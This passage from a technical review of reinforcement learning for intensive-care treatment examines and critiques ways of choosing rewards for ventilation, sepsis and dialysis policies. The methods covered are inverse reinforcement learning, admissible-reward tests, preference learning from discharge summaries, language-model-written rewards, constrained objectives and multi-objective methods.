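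A single test is a low minimum, given how many choices changed the doses in Lu's study. But sensitivity isn't always a defect. If no plausible change to the reward affected the treatment, there would be little point in designing it carefully. Policies A and B offer different trade-offs between oxygen and blood pressure, and somebody has to choose between them. The defect is hiding that choice inside a weight, which some methods avoid by keeping a set of admissible weights instead of settling on one.

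For a target-range reward, a useful report would include:

- every limit and weight, the alternatives tried and the reason for each;
- the number of seeds, and how often policies with the same reward disagree;
- how often a change of reward alters each recommended setting by a clinically important amount, split by severity of illness;
- each policy's estimated time below, inside and above every range, so that readers can apply their own weights;
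- the thresholds at which the preferred policy changes, such as the 60% share for oxygen;
- the scores of foolish policies and of clinicians' own practice under every reward;
- the results for bolder versions of the algorithm;
- the policies that the team rejected, and why;
- the assumptions that all the tested rewards have in common.

The last item needs only a few sentences and no computing. If researchers tested IntelliLung by varying only the weights and the limits listed under the procedure, they would report that every version counts an oxygen saturation of 97% as out of range, ignores the size of each breath and treats an old blood sample as current. A clinician could then judge those assumptions directly.

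## Learning the objective or replacing the single score

Sometimes no set of ranges and weights is defensible, because the panel can't agree, trials haven't tested most of the limits, and the recommended settings change with every plausible choice. Researchers have tried learning the reward from clinicians' decisions or notes, having a language model write it, and replacing the single score with fixed limits or several separate scores. Each method still depends on somebody's judgement of what is good for patients, but that judgement can be hidden, for example in a prompt or a line of code, where few clinicians would look for it.

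### Inferring weights from clinicians' decisions

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that would explain recorded decisions, rather than starting with a reward and finding a policy. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, applied it to 707 admissions of ventilated patients sedated with propofol. Every ten minutes, the policy chooses whether the patient should be on the ventilator and which of four propofol levels to give. The reward has seven terms with limits from the Pennsylvania extubation checklist, so only their weights are unknown.

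The method assumes that clinicians usually, but not always, choose the action with the highest Q-value:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q(s,a')}}$$

A larger α means that clinicians choose the best action more reliably. The algorithm tries a set of weights, learns the Q-values they imply, and calculates how probable the recorded decisions would be under those values. It then changes the weights slightly and repeats, favouring weights that make those decisions more probable.

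| Reward term | Equal weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs in range | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Sudden changes in vital signs | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Coming off the ventilator | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Staying off it | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Being off it while failing the checklist's oxygen conditions | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Each further step on the ventilator | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Going back on it | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors care most about stable vital signs and time on the ventilator. But the policy with learned weights matched 53.9% of clinicians' decisions in the test data, and the policy with equal weights matched 53.5%. If two different sets of weights explain the decisions about equally well, the decisions can't show which set the clinicians had in mind. This is a general problem with inferring rewards from behaviour. Even a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any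 behaviour, because it makes every action equally good.

Taken literally, the weights also imply that putting a patient back on the ventilator is one fourteenth as bad as ten more minutes on it. Few clinicians would agree with that trade-off, but reintubation is rare, so the records contain few decisions from which to learn its weight. The printed formula adds the ventilator-time term instead of subtracting it, although the text describes it as a cost. If the code does the same, the largest learned weight rewards keeping patients on the ventilator.

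Both policies matched over 99% of the ventilator decisions, but a rule that always left patients as they were would probably do as well, because the test admissions average more than 1,000 ten-minute steps and a patient's ventilator status changes only a few times. The learned reward best describes the care that the team classed as non-expert, since agreement on propofol doses was 63% among patients who needed the breathing tube more than once and 45% among those who came off the ventilator successfully at the first attempt.

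The method doesn't learn the limits, and the team excluded patients who died. The main remaining value judgement is that clinicians wanted whatever they usually did. Many ventilated patients in the Zurich study had a high PaO2. From such records, the method might infer that clinicians don't mind high oxygen, when some of them may not have got round to turning it down.

### Keeping only the weights that past records can support

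Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, start with weights that a designer proposes and check whether past records can support them. Their policy decides each hour whether a patient should be on the ventilator. They used 6,883 admissions, all ending in successful discharge, and a reward with three penalties:

1. time on the ventilator beyond 48 hours;
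2. reintubation;
3. the share of measurements outside their normal ranges while the patient is off the ventilator.

The third penalty is a target-range score turned upside down, with equal weights for all measurements.

For any proposed weights, the method trains a policy and gives it two tests. The first is *consistency with past care*. The policy's estimated value, *V*, must be close to the value of the clinicians' own treatment under the same weights:

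$$\frac{V_{\text{clinicians}}}{|1+\varepsilon|} \le V \le \frac{V_{\text{clinicians}}}{|1-\varepsilon|}$$

A policy that looks far better than clinicians fails the test, because the most likely explanation is that the designer left something out of the reward. But the test can be loose. With ε at 0.9, the setting for ventilation, a policy passes if its value is anywhere from about half to ten times the clinicians' value. The printed inequality also works only for positive values. Rewards made of penalties have negative totals, so the code presumably compares their absolute values.

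The second test is *reliable evaluation*. The method estimates a policy's value by giving more weight to recorded patients whose treatment resembles what the policy would have chosen. If only a few patients match, the estimate depends almost entirely on them. The policy passes if the lower confidence bound on its value isn't too far below the estimate.

The *effective sample size* shows how many patients the estimate really rests on. If ρ is the weight given to each patient, it is

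$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum \rho\right)^2}{\sum \rho^2}$$

If 100 patients have equal weights, the effective sample size is 100. If one has a weight of 50 and the other 99 each have a weight of 0.5, the effective sample size is about 4.

When the proposed weights fail either test, the algorithm searches for the nearest weights that pass. The first three proposals in the table each put the whole weight of 1 on a single penalty, and the fourth divides it equally among the penalties.

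| Proposed reward penalises | Adjusted weight for ventilation time | Adjusted weight for reintubation | Adjusted weight for abnormal measurements | Change in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only ventilation time | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.05 | from 2.0 to 13.3 |
| Only reintubation | −0.07 | 0.82 | 0.08 | from 24.6 to 32.7 |
| Only abnormal measurements | 0.25 | −0.06 | 0.68 | from 113.1 to 119.1 |
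| All three equally | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.40 | from 79.9 to 95.6 |

The first row starts with a reward that penalises only long ventilation. The best policy for that reward is to take everyone off the ventilator, which clinicians never did, so the estimate of its performance rests on the equivalent of two patients. Adding small penalties for reintubation and abnormal measurements raises this to 13.3 patients, which is still tiny for a test set of 3,883 admissions. With 13 patients, an estimated reintubation rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way.

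Two of the adjusted rewards contain a negative weight, which turns a penalty into a bonus. The reward in the second row favors long ventilation, and the one in the third favors reintubation. Neither bonus is defensible, but the tests miss the problem because they measure only whether the resulting policy resembles past care and can be evaluated. A designer should at least require all the weights to be positive.

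The deeper objection is that matching past care doesn't mean patients benefit. The weights that pass cluster around a heavy penalty for abnormal measurements off the ventilator, which favours keeping patients on it. Prasad and colleagues say this may reflect clinicians' tendency to underestimate how ready patients are to come off. The method therefore favours rewards that preserve this tendency, although the reward was meant to correct it and shorten ventilation.

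The tests are more useful for ruling out weights than for choosing them. An IntelliLung designer could collect every set of weights that panel members would defend and drop those whose policies can't be evaluated. The panel would then choose among the rest on clinical grounds.

### Learning from discharge summaries

Clinicians also record their judgement in words. When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary describing what happened and how well the patient recovered. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* uses these summaries to learn a reward for dosing fluids and vasopressors. A language model read the summaries of 25,370 intensive-care stays and scored each from 1 to 5:

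- 1: an abrupt death, possibly avoidable;
- 2: an expected death after a long decline or overwhelming illness;
- 3: survival with severe lasting damage or close to death;
- 4: partial recovery;
- 5: good recovery.

The team then paired patients with different scores and trained a neural network to give each four-hour step a reward, so that the patient with the higher score would also have the higher total. If *R* is a patient's total, the basic model of a preference for patient *i* over patient *j* is

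$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i} + e^{R_j}}$$

If two patients have totals of 2 and 1, the model assigns a 73% probability to the first being preferred. Pairs with a larger gap in scores, and summaries with more information about sepsis treatment, get more weight in training.

Three clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries. The language model gave exactly the same score as a clinician 72% of the time, and two clinicians agreed with each other 74% of the time. The model can therefore apply the scale about as well as a doctor, but this comparison doesn't test whether the scale is right, because the clinicians used the same one.

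The value judgement is in the prompt that defines the scale. The scale ranks a long, expected death above a sudden one. It places them as far apart as an expected death and survival with permanent dependence on a machine, or as partial and good recovery. Patients and families might disagree with all of this. The prompt also makes the model consider how frail the patient was on arrival, which treatment can't change. Zhao notes more generally that learning a reward from preferences or language doesn't remove the value judgement.

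To compare rewards, the team measured the distance between the doses each patient received and those a policy recommended. They checked whether patients with larger distances had worse outcomes, after adjusting for age, severity and other illnesses. The table shows the change in outcome for each standard deviation increase in distance. Support-free days are the days in the first week when a patient was alive and not on vasopressors, a ventilator or dialysis.

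| Reward behind the policy | Support-free days | Odds of death in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | −0.84 | × 1.62 |
| SOFA and lactate | −0.64 | × 1.65 |
| Survival | −0.62 | × 1.65 |
| NEWS2 | −0.49 | × 1.36 |
| None (random doses) | +0.21 | × 0.99 |

The policy learned from summaries had the strongest association with support-free days and about the same association with death as the policy trained on the survival reward. The ranking for support-free days was the same in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, except that survival moved ahead of SOFA and lactate.

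The last row is a reason for caution. Random doses can't be good advice, yet patients treated *less* like the random policy had significantly more support-free days. This is probably because a patient who gets no drugs is further from a random dose, on average, than one who gets a medium dose, and patients who need no drugs tend to do well. The same effect can make any policy that recommends low doses look better than it is, since its doses will be closest to those given to patients who needed little treatment. Days on vasopressors also don't count as support-free, so the outcome partly measures the treatment itself. Adjusting for initial severity removes only some of this.

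### Rewards written by a language model

Xu and colleagues go further in medR, where a language model writes the reward as computer code. The model first receives summary statistics for each measurement, including how often it is missing and how strongly it correlates with death. It selects about seven measurements, which clinicians check, and then writes many candidate rewards. The system keeps the candidate with the best balance on three automatic checks: whether the reward tracks survival and organ function, whether it avoids relying on old readings, and whether it favours improvement with little treatment.

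Each reward is a step reward of the kind that Ng and colleagues described, with a health score as the potential Φ, minus a cost for treatment. Many measurements contribute to Φ through a bell curve around a target *μ*,

$$e^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^2}$$

which is 1 at the target and falls smoothly on both sides. Other measurements simply score better the higher or lower they are. Each contribution shrinks as the reading gets older, which is a sensible answer to the problem of stale blood gases.

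The team tested medR on sepsis, ventilation and dialysis, and compared it with rewards for survival alone (±100), for step-by-step improvement, and for both together. They also tried having a language model score the steps directly or write the code without medR's structure. They considered the IntelliLung reward for ventilation but dropped it because it gave too little signal on their 2,168 patients. The table shows estimated returns, using the better of two medR versions for each task.

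| Policy | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Survival reward | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Survival and improvement | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| medR | −12.4 | −18.4 | −34.7 |

In dialysis, medR scores about the same as the survival reward. More importantly, another language model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the reward used for these estimates, so a high score may mean only that the two language models rate similar readings as good. The reported improvements of 60–77% over clinicians have no clear meaning because the scale has no natural zero.

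The prompt instructs the model to set targets by combining clinical knowledge with the patients' statistics. The sample code for dialysis treats the median patient as healthy, although the median dialysis patient is very ill. The code also contains arithmetic mistakes. It rescales each measurement from 0 to 1, so a potassium of 4.2 mmol/l should become 0.26, but it sets the target at 0.42, which corresponds to 5.2 mmol/l. The next table compares the scores of some ordinary values with those of values the sample code rates higher.

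| Sample reward | Measurement | Ordinary value | Score | Preferred value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilation | PaCO2 (mmHg) | 40 | 0.52 | 20 | 0.92 |
| Ventilation | Sedation scale (RASS) | 0 (alert and calm) | 0.00 | −2 (lightly sedated) | 1.00 |
| Dialysis | Potassium (mmol/l) | 4.2 | 0.07 | 5.2 | 1.00 |
| Dialysis | Creatinine (apparently mmol/l) | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |

A PaCO2 of 20 mmHg can dangerously reduce blood flow to the brain, but the code always gives lower values a better score. Oxygen saturation scores best at 100%, which is the opposite of the IntelliLung table's error. High creatinine is a sign of kidney failure, but the sample reward is higher at about five times the healthy level than at the healthy level itself.

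The treatment penalty has a hidden weight too. Φ can't exceed 1, so better readings can add at most 1 to the return over the whole stay. In the sample for ventilation, raising one setting by one level subtracts 0.056 from the reward each hour. At a discount factor of 0.99, a day of this subtracts 1.2 from the return, more than any improvement in the patient could add.

The printed dialysis code can't run because it uses a quantity it never defines, so the version used in training must have been at least slightly different. Still, anyone who calculates the reward at a few ordinary values can see all of these problems. Clinicians checked which measurements the model chose, but the paper describes no similar check of the targets.

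### Limits instead of penalties

A designer may be unable to say how many hours of poor oxygenation are as bad as an hour of severe shock, and yet be sure that severe shock should be very rare. A *constrained objective* lets the designer say exactly that. It separates the reward *r* from a cost *c* and puts a ceiling κ on the expected total cost:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le \kappa$$

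For IntelliLung, the cost could be 1 for every hour with a MAP below 50 mmHg. The algorithm would then look for the policy with the best range score among those that keep such hours below the ceiling. Many algorithms do this by turning the cost back into a penalty and raising its weight until the policy meets the ceiling, so the designer chooses the ceiling but doesn't have to set the weight.

A fixed penalty can't guarantee this. Suppose raising PEEP brings all three oxygen readings into range, which adds 0.5 to the hourly score, but carries a 1% risk of a collapse in blood pressure. If the penalty for a collapse is 20, the expected loss is 0.2, so the policy raises PEEP. If the penalty is 100, the expected loss is 1, but the policy still raises PEEP if the readings will stay in range for three hours, which adds 1.5. Zhao therefore argues that hard clinical exclusions shouldn't be represented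 only as large negative rewards, because a policy can still violate them when it gains enough reward elsewhere.

The constrained objective has a similar weakness, because its ceiling applies to an average. Ignoring discounting, a ceiling of 0.1 hours per patient allows one patient in a hundred to spend ten hours in severe shock if the other 99 spend none. An absolute ban avoids this but works only for things the software controls. A designer can forbid breaths above 8 ml/kg but not a MAP below 50, because some patients will reach that whatever the ventilator does.

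The cost can also be learned from past care, as Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) tried to do for sepsis in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*. An earlier algorithm had recommended vasopressor doses above 0.75 µg/kg/min in 7.4% of cases, compared with 2.3% for physicians. The team trained a model to imitate clinicians, set its target reward unrealistically high, and treated the results as examples of unsafe care. They then trained a cost function to be low for real treatment and high for the generated examples.

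With the learned cost, the policy never recommended a dose above 0.75. The policy from a hand-written cost also stayed within that limit, but only because it gave no vasopressor at all. Fang and colleagues consider the learned-cost policy a reasonable middle way, but its highest dose was 0.11, near the bottom of the 0.1–0.2 range they give as typical, so it would probably undertreat patients in severe shock. Estimates of the policy's value also conflict. One method ranked it first of ten, and another ranked it last, behind random doses and a policy of giving everyone the maximum dose.

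Later work has mostly improved the algorithms. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) combines expected reward and safety in the Q-values and tests the method on standard benchmark tasks, not patient records. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) matters more for choosing safe ranges. It shows that these methods recover all the states from which the expert can no longer avoid failure, which is a larger set than the failures themselves. For a robot steering round a tree, this set includes positions where the robot hasn't yet hit the tree but is bound to.

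By the same logic, a lower MAP limit learned from clinicians would mark the pressure at which those clinicians, with their drugs and staffing, could no longer prevent organ damage, rather than the pressure at which the damage occurs. Software that controls only the ventilator has fewer ways to raise blood pressure and would need to act earlier, so it couldn't safely use the same limit.

### Keeping the objectives apart

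The last option is to keep the scores separate until the software reaches the bedside. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Controlled Trial Analysis*, Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2010) proposed learning a policy from clinical trial data and giving it to a clinician. Their algorithm finds the best action for every possible weighting at once. Randomised data are a major advantage here because severity of illness doesn't determine who gets which treatment.

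With two rewards, let *s* be the weight of the first and 1 − *s* the weight of the second. At the final decision, the value of each action is

$$s\,Q_1 + (1-s)\,Q_2$$

which is a straight line when plotted against *s*. The best action at any weighting is the one whose line is highest. The algorithm then works backwards. At earlier decisions, the best later action also depends on *s*, so each line becomes a chain of straight pieces, and the algorithm keeps track of where they join.

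Here is an invented example for a ventilated patient, with the estimated hours in range over the next day under five PEEP settings:

| PEEP (cmH2O) | Oxygen in range | MAP in range | Best when oxygen's share of the weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 hours | 22 hours | below 25% |
| 8 | 15 hours | 21 hours | never |
| 10 | 19 hours | 20 hours | 25–67% |
| 14 | 22 hours | 14 hours | above 67% |
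| 16 | 21 hours | 11 hours | never |

A PEEP of 16 is worse than 14 for both oxygenation and blood pressure, so the software can drop it without anyone having to weigh one against the other. The remaining options could appear on the screen as one sentence: "PEEP 10, unless for this patient an hour of poor oxygenation is more than twice as bad as an hour of low blood pressure (then 14) or less than a third as bad (then 6)." A clinician who knows that the patient has long-standing kidney disease might give blood pressure more weight. With the IntelliLung weights, the software would choose 14 without showing that other weights would favor 10 or 6.

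The display should also show how uncertain the thresholds are. If a PEEP of 10 gave 17 hours of good oxygenation instead of 19, it would be best only for weights between 33% and 55%. A weighted sum can also miss reasonable compromises. No weighting selects a PEEP of 8, even though no other setting beats it on both measures.

Lizotte et al.'s *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions* extends the method to any number of rewards. Its example is a decision aid for schizophrenia that keeps symptoms, weight gain and quality of life separate. Patients can reasonably differ on how much weight gain they would accept for fewer symptoms. Such treatment involves a few decisions months apart, which leaves time to discuss them. An average IntelliLung episode has about 97 hourly decisions, and the number of straight pieces can grow quickly with each decision. Nobody could discuss the trade-off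 every hour, so staff would have to set the weighting once and review it, perhaps on the daily round.

The weights can also come from the patient. *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2023) infers each patient's priorities from indirect measurements and fits the treatment rule to those priorities. Its main case is a trial for chronic back pain. Most ventilated patients are too ill or sedated to take part in this way, so relatives would usually have to speak for them.

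Some clinicians would rather rank objectives than weigh them, for instance by securing blood pressure first and considering oxygen only when two options are about equal on blood pressure. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) learns such rankings from comparisons between options. In one of its experiments on simulated cancer treatment, the true preferences came from a weighted sum, yet the ranked model predicted them about as well as a weighted one. Comparisons alone may therefore not show whether clinicians rank or weigh objectives, so a designer should ask them. With a ranking, the designer must still choose how close two options must be to count as equal.

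If the software has to give a single recommendation, it can use the separate scores to narrow the options rather than to make the final choice. *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* (2023) first uses all the rewards to shorten the list of actions for each state, then chooses from that list using only the main outcome, such as survival. For IntelliLung, the software would use the range score to rule out settings that look poor, then choose among the rest based on survival or ventilator-free days. A badly chosen weight would then matter less. A bad limit could still do harm. For example, an upper PaO2 limit of 80 mmHg might remove the best setting before the software considers survival.
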